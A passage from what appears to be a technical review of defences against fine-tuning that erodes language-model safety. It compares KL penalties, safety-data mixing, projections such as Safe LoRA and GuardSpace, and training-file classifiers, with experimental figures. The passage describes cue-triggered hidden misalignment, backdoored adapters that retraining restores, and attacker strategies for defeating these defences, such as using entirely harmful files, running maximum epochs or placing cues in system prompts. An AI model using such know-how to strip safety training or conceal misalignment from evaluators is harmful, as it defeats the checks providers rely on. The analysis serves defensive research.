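| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Selected data, 1% | 11.8% | 51.0% |
| Selected data, 5% | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Selected data, 50% | 0.1% | 51.1% |

Strengthening the drift penalty suppressed both the side effect and what the training file taught, while adding data suppressed only the side effect. Adding data therefore only partly helps a customer who doesn't know that the training file is flawed. The model no longer praises tyrants in casual conversation, but it gives as much bad medical advice as before.

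The penalty can also stop a model from learning a legitimate task. In one test, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to 30–38%, depending on difficulty. Accuracy stayed at 1% or less with the KL penalty, but was 32–39% with selected data.

However, few customers would fine-tune a model to redefine arithmetic. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%. The insurer's task is closer than either of these to what the base model already does, so a moderate penalty might reduce performance on it only a little.

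Preventive steering had the best safety results but failed badly in reinforcement learning. Without steering, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the main experiments it fell to 38%. A provider that offers reinforcement learning alongside other fine-tuning would need to treat the two differently.

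These figures are limited because most come from a single training run, and the researchers chose the strength of each measure after trials on the same datasets. The 1% row raises a question about Amazon's Nova Forge recipes, in which safety examples make up as little as 0.5% of the mixture. The comparison isn't direct, because Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary answers to harmless requests. Much of the rest of Amazon's half of the mixture may be similar and protect the model in the same way.

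### Why another experiment favoured the penalty

Another team trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and reached the opposite ranking. To protect the model, the team used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Mixing them into the training data without extra weight didn't prevent broad misalignment, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and preserving task performance.

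The number of added examples doesn't explain the difference, since 5% of 5,400 is only 270. The data on which each team measured drift probably matters more. Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the customer's data, so it worked directly against the customer's training. The other team applied it to the protective examples, which left the model freer to learn the medical answers.

Mixing in safety examples trains the model to reproduce their answers, and the second team acknowledged that some of its answers weren't particularly well aligned. A KL penalty on the same text instead keeps the model close to the base model's probabilities, so flaws in the answers do less damage. Mixing worked better for the second team when the safety examples were more varied.

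The two teams also used different thresholds for misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100, while the other team counted any answer below 80 as a failure. A model whose answers had become slightly callous could pass the first test and fail the second.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined this kind of disagreement on the two Qwen2.5 models and found that no single property of the added data explained it. Much of the disagreement came from the short test questions. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, so a provider that relied on the short questions could misjudge how well a safeguard works.

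Safety data may also protect mainly the subjects it covers. In a second experiment by the team that favoured the penalty, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became sycophantic and also confirmed wrong answers, including on other subjects. Safety examples about capital cities, in which the assistant corrected the user, did not prevent this on the divisor problems, and only safety examples about divisors did.

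### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Mixing can also hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the customer's data. Dubiński and colleagues found this with insecure code and again with a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. GPT-4o trained on the recipes gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

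Adding the safety data afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Even after all 10,000, models could look aligned on the standard questions and still be misaligned when the prompt contained a code-related cue. A provider that repaired a model this way and tested it on the standard questions could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

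Mai and Kaczér (2026), two of the researchers who compared the measures, later found the same weakness in mixing in safety data. In *ContextLift*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal and medical advice with 20% ordinary safety data. They then put a sentence before each test question, such as a remark that the user was busy changing the company's passwords. The questions themselves were still general, such as how to make money quickly.

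Their explanation is that the mixed file contains a misleading pattern. Every example that mentions a medical situation has a bad answer, and the safety examples, which have good answers, never mention one. The model can therefore learn to give bad answers whenever a medical situation is mentioned, whatever the user asks. Adding more safety data of the same kind doesn't break the pattern, because none of it pairs a medical situation with a good answer.

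ContextLift creates the missing pairs by taking opening sentences from the customer's own prompts, stopping before the first request, and attaching them to copies of ordinary safety examples. For example, it might put a remark about alarming security alerts before a question about a cartoon character and keep the original good answer. These copies replace half of the safety data, so the job takes no longer. It needs no other model, and nobody has to work out what the customer's prompts are about.

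| Measure | Security: no cue / cue | Legal: no cue / cue | Medical: no cue / cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% / 63.4% | 37.7% / 69.5% | 34.4% / 75.3% |
| 20% ordinary safety data | 1.9% / 18.9% | 2.9% / 41.9% | 5.6% / 58.2% |
| 20% ContextLift data | 1.2% / 2.6% | 1.7% / 6.1% | 6.0% / 12.8% |

As a check, Mai and Kaczér duplicated the safety examples without adding any sentences, and misalignment under a cue stayed as high as with ordinary safety data. Adding sentences from everyday conversations closed about three quarters of the gap. Safety examples therefore seem to work better when they resemble real messages, where people often describe their situation before making a request, and better still when those situations come from the customer's own file.

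The method reduced accuracy on four legitimate tasks by at most 1.3 percentage points. But if a customer's prompts contain no opening remarks, as in a file of contract clauses, the software finds nothing to copy. It also ignores cues in system prompts or output formats, such as the Python string that triggered misbehaviour in the earlier experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. The sentences it does copy are the ones most likely to contain personal details. Many messages in the insurer's file would begin with an accident or an illness, and the model would train on some of them an extra time.

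### Penalties on selected words and features

A penalty on all of a model's outputs can block learning, so some researchers apply it only to the parts that seem to matter for safety. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a method that restricts the KL penalty to 50 tokens. To choose them, the researchers gave harmful requests to a safety-trained model and to the base model it was trained from, then picked the tokens whose probability the safety training had raised most. These include "I", "cannot" and "but".

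These tokens seem to influence refusals. Making them more probable in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the share to 41.5%, while changing 50 random tokens made almost no difference.

During the customer's job, PACT compares the two models' probabilities for the listed tokens at each position in the customer's answers. It gives the most weight to the most safety-relevant tokens. Other words are largely free to change, so the insurer's model can learn to talk about deductibles. The insurer might find it harder to teach the model a house style that always uses "we", because "I" is one of the protected tokens.

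The base model is a poor standard for comparison on harmful training examples, because it is less likely to refuse once its context includes the start of a compliant answer. PACT therefore combines the predictions the base model makes with the user's message and without it.

The researchers tested PACT on four models and three tasks, with 0% to 10% harmful data in the training file. After training, 5.75–9.27% of harmful requests succeeded on StrongReject and 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench, two standard test sets. Task accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The tests are relevant to the insurer because they include files without harmful data. There is less reason to be confident that PACT prevents emergent misalignment, because a model that recommends poisoned muffins is responding to a request that doesn't call for a refusal such as "I cannot".

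In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) take a similar approach to emergent misalignment but penalise internal features instead of words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They compare a base model with a misaligned version to find the features that changed most. Then they adjust those features one at a time and keep the ones that can make the base model misbehave and make the misaligned version behave better.

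For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z_current − z_base)²

where z is the strength of the feature. If the base model's value is 2 and the current model's is 5, the penalty is 9. If the current value is 1, there is no penalty, because the feature has moved in the safe direction. For features that fall with misalignment, the comparison runs the other way.

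Ustaomeroglu and Qu used features found with bad financial advice to reduce emergent misalignment by an average of 93% when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six kinds of flawed data. The features therefore also worked for data from other subjects, which is important for a provider that can't predict what customers will upload. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model learned the narrow task about 4% less well.

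When training continued for much longer, misalignment came back even though the penalty was still in force. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers to the same effect. A provider using this method would also need to cap epochs. Kaczér and colleagues report a related weakness in KL penalties from earlier work, in which a short period of further training without the penalty brought broad misalignment back. If a customer can start a new job from a protected model, the provider has to apply the penalty to that job too.

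### What happens in longer jobs

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures over longer jobs with harmful data. Some failed by the fifth epoch, and the harmful-response rate exceeded 30% within ten epochs. Several hosted services permit jobs of that length.

Lu and colleagues argue that a large model has so many adjustable weights that training can nearly always get around a restriction. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights very close to the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73%. Learning an ordinary task moved the weights more than twice as far, so tightening a distance limit would have blocked the legitimate training before the harmful training.

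The overall drift of internal features also stayed nearly constant while the harmful-response rate rose from 12% to 59%. This may help explain why the penalty on feature distance did so little in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues. Such a penalty measures how far the features have moved but not whether the movement affects refusals.

Another of their experiments is relevant to limits on rank. They used rank-one adapters and fixed one of the two matrices in each at random values, so training could adjust only the other. The model still learned to comply with harmful requests in every trial. Removing refusals therefore doesn't require a higher rank, or even a carefully chosen direction.

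Lu and colleagues propose measuring drift at the one point that every answer has to pass through. Just before a model picks a token, it computes a final list of numbers, the final hidden state, and derives every token's score from it. Their method takes a few harmful requests, called anchors, and penalises changes in that state:

L_safety = (1/K) Σ ‖h_current(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

Here K is the number of anchors, xᵢ is one of the harmful requests and h is the final state after the model has read that request. If that state doesn't change and the provider freezes the layer that converts the state into scores, the model will begin its answer to that request exactly as before. Experiments are needed to determine whether the protection extends to other requests.

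The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each training file. The table shows averages over the tasks. DeepAlign, Vaccine and Booster are earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning.

| Method | Harmful-response rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5 |
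| DeepAlign | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor, 8 anchors | 5.7% | 78.2 |

Even a single anchor kept the harmful-response rate below 10% on a test of 1,000 other requests, so the protection must extend well beyond the anchor itself. The method also remained effective over 50 epochs. However, the anchors, the attacker's examples and the test requests all came from different parts of one dataset, BeaverTails, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harmful request than a test on a separate collection would be.

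The method is also narrow because it directly controls only how the model starts to answer a harmful request. The main test counts harmful responses to such requests, so a low score wouldn't rule out malicious answers to innocent questions.

### Customers who know the defence

Most of these experiments use training files that the researchers fixed in advance, so they are a fair test of how the defences handle accidents and flawed data. But a malicious customer can design the file after learning how the provider protects its models. Kaczér and colleagues leave robustness to such files for future work.

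An attacker's simplest response is to use more harmful data. The main results for Safety Anchor come from files with 10% harmful examples, and those for PACT from files with up to 10%, but an attacker can submit a file of only harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did. The attacker can also request the maximum number of epochs, which was enough to defeat several earlier defences without any special knowledge of them.

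A more careful attacker could use cues, and Mai and Kaczér acknowledge that knowing which cues work could help someone design data whose effects stay hidden in standard tests. ContextLift counters some of these cues by copying sentences from the attacker's own prompts into the safety data. But it draws only on the opening of the user's first message, so an attacker who knew this could put the cue in the system prompt.

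Keeping the safety data secret would make such attacks harder to plan, but not impossible, because the attacker can see which kinds of request the fine-tuned model still refuses.

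## Does projecting an update onto a safety subspace keep the model safe?

A drift penalty only discourages change, so a customer's data can outweigh it. A stricter approach removes part of the weight change. It relies on a safety subspace, a set of directions in the model's weights or internal features that supposedly underlies its safe behaviour. A provider that knew those directions could correct the insurer's adapter with a few matrix multiplications.

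Researchers disagree about which part of the update to keep. Some keep the part inside the safety subspace, on the theory that changes resembling the original safety training are harmless. Others keep only the part outside it, so that the customer's training can't disturb whatever produces refusals.

### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

The best-known method of the first type comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It needs the weights of the base model and of an earlier version without safety training. Meta published both for Llama 2, and a provider of a closed model would have both in its own archives. For each weight matrix, the software subtracts one from the other:

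V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V records everything that changed between the two versions, so it reflects learning to hold a conversation as well as learning to refuse.

When the customer's job ends, the software multiplies each matrix's update ΔW by a matrix built from V. Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for that matrix:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Here ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first formula is the standard projection formula. The second is an approximation that took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2, and Safe LoRA uses it by default.

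The software then measures how closely the new version of the update points in the same direction as the original:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. A similarity of 1 means the matrices point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the software replaces ΔW with CΔW; otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged. This requires no training or safety data.

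### Why the default formula is not a projection

A very small example shows what the two formulas do. Suppose V is a 2 by 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, written diag(2, 1). Then VᵀV is diag(4, 1), its inverse is diag(0.25, 1), and

Ĉ = diag(2 × 0.25 × 2, 1 × 1 × 1) = diag(1, 1)

This is the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. The same happens whenever V is square and invertible, because the terms cancel. An exact projection removes part of an update only if V has no effect at all along some directions, which will rarely be true of the difference between two versions of a large trained matrix.

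The default formula gives a different result. The Frobenius norm of V is √5, or about 2.24, so

C ≈ diag(1.79, 0.45)

Multiplying by C enlarges the first row of the update by 79% and shrinks the second by 55%, but removes neither. Applying a true projection twice has the same effect as applying it once. Applying C twice gives diag(3.2, 0.2), so C is a rescaling that favours the directions in which V is largest, rather than a projection.

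The rescaling also depends on the overall size of V. If V were diag(0.02, 0.01), C would be about diag(0.018, 0.0045) and would shrink any update to less than 2% of its size. An exact projection would be the same for both versions of V. When the two models' weights are close together, Safe LoRA may therefore nearly delete the adapter from the layers it corrects.

One published result is hard to reconcile with the exact formula. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Correcting it with Ĉ reduced the score to 1.18. If V had been invertible, Ĉ would have left the harmful adapter unchanged. Perhaps V was not invertible in practice, or rounding errors in the inversion produced a matrix other than the identity.

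Even a true projection onto these directions can keep an update that undoes safety training, because a subspace contains the negative of every vector in it. If a customer's training exactly reversed the safety training, so that ΔW = −V, the update would lie entirely inside the subspace that V defines, and a projection would keep all of it. In the example above, the default formula gives −V a similarity of 0.94, well above the thresholds that researchers have used, so the software would leave the update unchanged. A low-rank adapter can't reverse all of V, but it can reverse the largest directions.

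### Results on Llama

The table shows harmful-response rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 3.0% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. Any reply that contained none of the phrases on a list of refusal phrases counted as harmful.

| Training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
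| 1,000 dialogue summaries | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% |

The 86.7% for Alpaca is far above the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found with the same model and dataset. Part of the gap comes from the judges, since Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the worst harmfulness grade. Training also ran for five epochs here, compared with one in the earlier experiment.

The first row may be the least informative result, although it looks like the strongest. Hsu and colleagues corrected every layer in that test, and the corrected model was almost identical to the original on all their measures, including a score for general conversation (6.34, against 6.31 before fine-tuning). Deleting the adapter would have produced the same outcome. Because the training file contained nothing worth learning, the test can't show whether the correction removes only the harmful changes or everything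 the model learned.

The summaries are a better test because the model had something to learn. With a threshold of 0.35, the software corrected only seven layers, about 11% of the total. Ordinary LoRA had raised the model's summarisation score from 34% to 50.7%, and the score was still 49.8% after the correction. Deleting the adapter from those seven layers might have worked equally well, in which case V would be useful for choosing layers but not for correcting them.

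On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers had to correct about 35% of the layers, which lowered the harmful-response rate after training on the summaries and harmful examples from 20.6% to 10.3%. Mixing ten safety examples into the training file gave a slightly lower rate, 8.5%.

### An outside test, and a gentler correction

In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA on two newer models while developing a successor to it. They trained each model for three epochs on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. A phrase list again identified refusals, this time on AdvBench. Each cell below gives the harmful-response rate, then the instruction-following score.

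| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% / 73.6 | 2.5% / 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% / 83.0 | 48.9% / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% / 80.9 | 4.0% / 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% / 81.6 | 54.6% / 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2 | 1.4% / 85.8 |

With the same data and default threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA repaired Gemma almost completely but did not repair Llama at all. At a threshold of 0.35, it corrected very few matrices and made almost no difference. A provider could probably find a suitable threshold for each base model, but only by evaluating fine-tuned models. Even then, the right threshold might vary with the customer's data.

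CSULoRA replaces the threshold with a gradual correction. It first finds the main directions of V, keeping enough to account for 95% of V's squared size. Because this drops the weakest directions, the resulting projections are genuine. A weight matrix maps some directions in its input to some directions in its output, so the method builds a projection P_R for the input and P_L for the output.

Together they split the update into four blocks. The first, P_L ΔW P_R, lies inside the safety subspace on both sides, two others lie inside it on one side only, and the last lies outside it on both. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

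γ = 1 / (1 + E / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total))

where E is the squared size of the block in question, E_inside that of the first block and E_total that of the whole update. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues derive the factor from an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on everything outside the subspace.

Suppose the four blocks account for 5%, 15%, 20% and 60% of an update. The denominator is then 5 + 5 = 10, and the last three blocks keep 40%, 33% and 14% of their size. If the first block instead accounted for 60% and the others for 10%, 20% and 10%, those three would keep 87%, 76% and 87%. The method therefore barely changes updates that mostly resemble V. It also never deletes a block, since the factor can't fall below about 5%.

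CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Llama kept 60% of its improvement in following instructions, and Gemma did better than with ordinary LoRA. These results are impressive, but they come from one training run per model, in a test by the method's own developers. The researchers chose contaminated data because ordinary data didn't consistently damage safety in their setup, so the experiment doesn't cover the insurer's job. CSULoRA also has the same problem with signs as Safe LoRA, because it would preserve the main directions of −V along with those of V.

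The next fine-tuning job may also undo a correction made after training. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a related projection on adapters with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a trigger. The projection reduced the trigger's success rate to 0%, but one epoch of training on five examples restored it to 100%.

### Keeping updates away from refusals

SaLoRA, listed in the table above, belongs to the second type. It adds a fixed safety module that keeps the adapter's effect on internal features at right angles to the features behind the model's refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate test in which a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after benign training with SaLoRA, up from 82% before training. Ordinary LoRA also raised refusals, to 95%, so there was no damage to prevent. When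 5% of the training data was harmful, models trained with SaLoRA gave harmful responses 84% of the time for Llama and 88% for Qwen, only slightly below the 94–96% with ordinary LoRA.

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, developed, takes a similar idea further. Instead of comparing two sets of weights, it runs the base model on a sample of harmful requests and records the inputs that each weight matrix receives. These form the columns of a matrix X, from which the software computes C = XXᵀ. (This C has nothing to do with Safe LoRA's.)

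The software uses C twice. First, it breaks the weight matrix into components and ranks them by how much they contribute to the output on harmful requests. It freezes the high-ranking components and builds the trainable adapter from the lowest-ranking ones. An ordinary LoRA adapter starts at zero, whereas this one starts as a piece of the original model that contributes little to the output on harmful requests.

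Second, the software finds the null space of C, the set of input directions that never occur in X, and inserts a projection P onto that space:

output = (W' + BAP) × input

W' is the frozen part. For any input in the sample, P gives zero, so the adapter contributes nothing:

BAPX = 0

This holds however the customer's data changes A and B. If every layer works this way, the first layer's output on a sampled request can't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the model. This is closer to a proof than any of the other methods offers, but it applies only to the harmful requests in the sample. A new request will usually have some component in the null space, where the adapter can still change the layer's output. The model's reply also produces new inputs, so the guarantee would cover the start of the answer but not necessarily the rest.

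A larger sample would cover more requests but leave the adapter fewer directions to learn in. If a layer has 4,096 input directions, the inputs from a few hundred requests of 20 words each could span all of them. The exact null space would then contain only zero, and the adapter could learn nothing. The usual fix is to treat directions that hardly occur as if they never did, which makes the guarantee approximate.

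The reported results are good for customers with ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful-response rate of 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, an earlier method that penalises updates along harmful directions. Accuracy was also slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 28.0% against 26.0%. Averaged over three tasks, the harmful-response rate was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 8.1% with AsFT.

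GuardSpace estimates its directions from harmful requests, so, like PACT and Safety Anchor, it may do little against emergent misalignment.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

All these methods assume that changes to safety and changes to other behaviour lie along different directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They built one set of candidate subspaces from the strongest directions of V and another from the change produced by training only on safe answers.

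In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, varying how many directions it included. For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size. If V marked out safe changes, projecting onto its directions should have kept the effect of the mathematics problems and discarded that of the harmful examples. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, with accuracy on mathematics followed by harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

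| Share of directions kept | Strongest directions of V | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 61% / 1.47 | 61% / 1.47 |
| 25% | 64% / 1.58 | 63% / 1.50 |
| 50% | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 |
| 75% | 68% / 1.76 | 65% / 1.75 |
| All (no projection) | 73% / 1.99 | 73% / 1.99 |

Accuracy and harm rose together. At 25% and 50%, the directions of V let through slightly more harm than random ones, which is the opposite of what would support Safe LoRA. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions of V are those along which any training has a large effect, whether the data is useful or harmful.

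They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions respectively, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, whereas a dedicated safety subspace should have produced a large overlap between harmful training and the reversal of safety training. A similar comparison of the models' internal features found no region specific to harmful prompts.

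This is strong evidence against the particular subspaces that Safe LoRA and CSULoRA use, but weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists. The overlap measure mostly reflects the largest directions of each update, so it could miss a small direction with a decisive effect on refusals. An earlier pruning study suggests that such small structures exist, since removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

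In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for safety directions by comparing the gradients for safe answers with those for mathematics and code. A gradient shows how training would move the weights at a given moment. The safety gradients lay mostly in a few directions, while the others spread over many, and the two kinds often pointed in opposing directions. A single safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction.

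Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the conflicting part from the customer's gradient. In the simplest case there is one safety direction s, of length 1, and the customer's gradient is g. If g·s is negative, the next training step would make safe answers less probable, so the software replaces g with

g' = g − (g·s)s

With s = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The model still learns along the second direction but no longer moves against the first. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that SPF restored nearly all of the original safety in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, even with harmful data. They also report that it did not reduce performance on the customer's task.

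The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Even if safety gradients occupy only a few directions, other gradients can lie in those directions too, and customers' gradients must overlap with the safety gradients if they often oppose them. Ponkshe and colleagues also studied the total change from a long period of earlier training, much of it about conversation. That change could be a poor guide to safety even if the gradient at one moment were a good one.

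Researchers disagree about how much usefulness a model loses when projection suppresses harm. Ponkshe and colleagues expect any linear projection that suppresses harm to reduce usefulness by a comparable amount. SPF and CSULoRA appear to be counterexamples. CSULoRA removed all the added harm from Llama while keeping 60% of the benefit. None of these groups tested the others' methods on the same models and data, so the difference in results could come from the method, the measure of harm or the task.

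*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares models trained on three sets of benign examples: those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, and a random selection. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, which suggests that conflict between gradients is only one of the ways in which safety fails. This doesn't refute SPF, because even the least conflicting examples might share some general conflict that SPF could remove.

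### Directions that become unsafe during training

Many methods estimate the safety subspace only once. The method in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), for example, uses a guard model, which is a classifier that screens prompts or answers. It computes the subspace from the differences between the guard model's internal features on harmful and harmless prompts, then holds it fixed throughout fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that such a one-time estimate gives false reassurance, because training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them.

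A model with two weights illustrates the argument. Let x affect only the customer's task and let y affect safety, and suppose that training minimises

L(x, y) = −x − xy

starting from x = 0 and y = 0. At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and looks perfectly safe. Once x is above zero, increasing y also reduces the loss, and training begins to push on y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows with t⁴, and training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage.

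Springer and colleagues generalise this with an expansion of the path that the weights take. If θ* is the starting point, g the initial gradient of the customer's loss and H the matrix of its curvature, then after time t

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The first term can be at right angles to the sensitive directions even when the second is not. The researchers call this curvature coupling and conclude that, whenever it is present, damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time.

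The last step of the proof has a gap. The lower bound on the damage includes an unknown error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times. At t = 0.1, for instance, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The fourth-power law holds in the two-weight example, where the damage is exactly proportional to y², but the general argument doesn't establish it without a further assumption about the error.

The theorem also describes ordinary training, without any projection. In the example, a provider could keep y at zero by removing the change in y from every step, or could reset y to zero after training. The argument therefore shows that checking only the initial direction is not enough, but projection at every step or at the end would fail only if the sensitive directions moved. Springer and colleagues say that these directions do move and recommend tracking them. However, their mathematics only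 puts an upper limit on how fast the directions can turn, and they tested no projection method.

Their experiments examined a different part of the theory. The researchers scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions, then compared this movement score with the model's harmfulness on AdvBench, graded from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning, the movement score separated most of the harmful and misleading datasets from the benign ones. Under LoRA it showed no such clear relationship, so it would be of little use to a service that trains adapters. The researchers didn't measure curvature coupling because it requires too much computation for models of this size.

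In these results, the effect of fine-tuning on harmfulness depended heavily on the base model. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 100 mathematics problems with LoRA raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.63. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the same problems barely changed its harmfulness, which went from 1.11 to 1.10. If curvature is the cause, it must differ greatly between the two models.

### An experiment that could decide

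The dispute comes down to three possibilities. There may be a usable safety subspace that stays in place during training, safety and useful learning may share the same directions, or a usable subspace may exist but move. One experiment could distinguish them by training the same base model on the same files in several ways:

| Treatment during training | Fixed safety subspace | Shared directions | Moving safety subspace |
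|---|---|---|---|
| Remove changes along safety directions estimated once | Model stays safe and learns the task | Harm and learning fall together | Works at first, fails in longer jobs |
| Remove changes along safety directions estimated repeatedly | Same as estimating once | Harm and learning fall together | Keeps working for longer |
| Remove changes along the same number of random directions | Little protection | About as good as safety directions | Little protection |

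Another control should shrink the whole update by a constant factor until the model is as safe as the projected one. If the shrunken model performs the customer's task as well, the projection adds nothing, and the provider could have trained less. This control would also settle whether Safe LoRA selectively removes harm or mostly weakens the whole adapter.

The researchers would need to estimate the safety directions from one set of harmful requests and test on another. They would also need to fine-tune for ten or twenty epochs, because earlier defences weakened in longer jobs. The training files should include ordinary customer data and subtly bad advice as well as harmful examples, and the tests should include innocuous questions to detect emergent misalignment.

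## What do checks on the training file and the finished model establish?

Limits, penalties and projections all change what a job does to the model. A provider can also leave the training unchanged and only decide whether the job may go ahead. Before training, the provider runs a classifier on the customer's file and rejects the file if the classifier labels too many examples as harmful. After training, a deployment gate sends prompts to the finished model and scores its answers. Both checks are quick. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Kathleen Fraser and colleagues, reproduces a job log in which OpenAI's gate took 13 minutes, after about 42 minutes of training.

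### What a classifier can find in a training file

The classifier scores each example for every type of harmful content, such as violence or hate. The provider's software counts the examples whose scores exceed a threshold and compares the count with a limit. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't describe such a check, but the company evidently runs one. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, a customer posted an error message that gives "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" as a possible reason for rejecting a file.

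The limit has to allow for the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for its public moderation model, using a measure (the area under the precision-recall curve) on which 1 means that the model flags every harmful text and nothing else. The model scores 0.950 on sexual content, 0.747 on instructions for illegal acts and 0.637 on threatening harassment. OpenAI doesn't say that it screens fine-tuning files with this model, but some categories appear much harder to classify than others. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that the same model flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, including a passage about what death is. The share could easily be higher for an insurer's file that describes many injuries.

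Customers can't predict the outcome by running the public model themselves, if their reports are accurate. *Fine-tuning blocked* claims that the public model flagged nothing in a customer's file, even at a threshold of 0.001, and that GPT-3.5 had accepted the same file. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes the same mismatch for another customer and asks whether OpenAI adds up risk across a whole file. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either account.

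Files that make a model less safe without containing anything to flag are a more serious problem than wrongly rejected files. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on the HarmBench set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began explaining how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed. According to *DataShield* (2026), standard toxicity filters, including OpenAI's moderation model, fail to detect the harmless-looking examples that cause this kind of damage.

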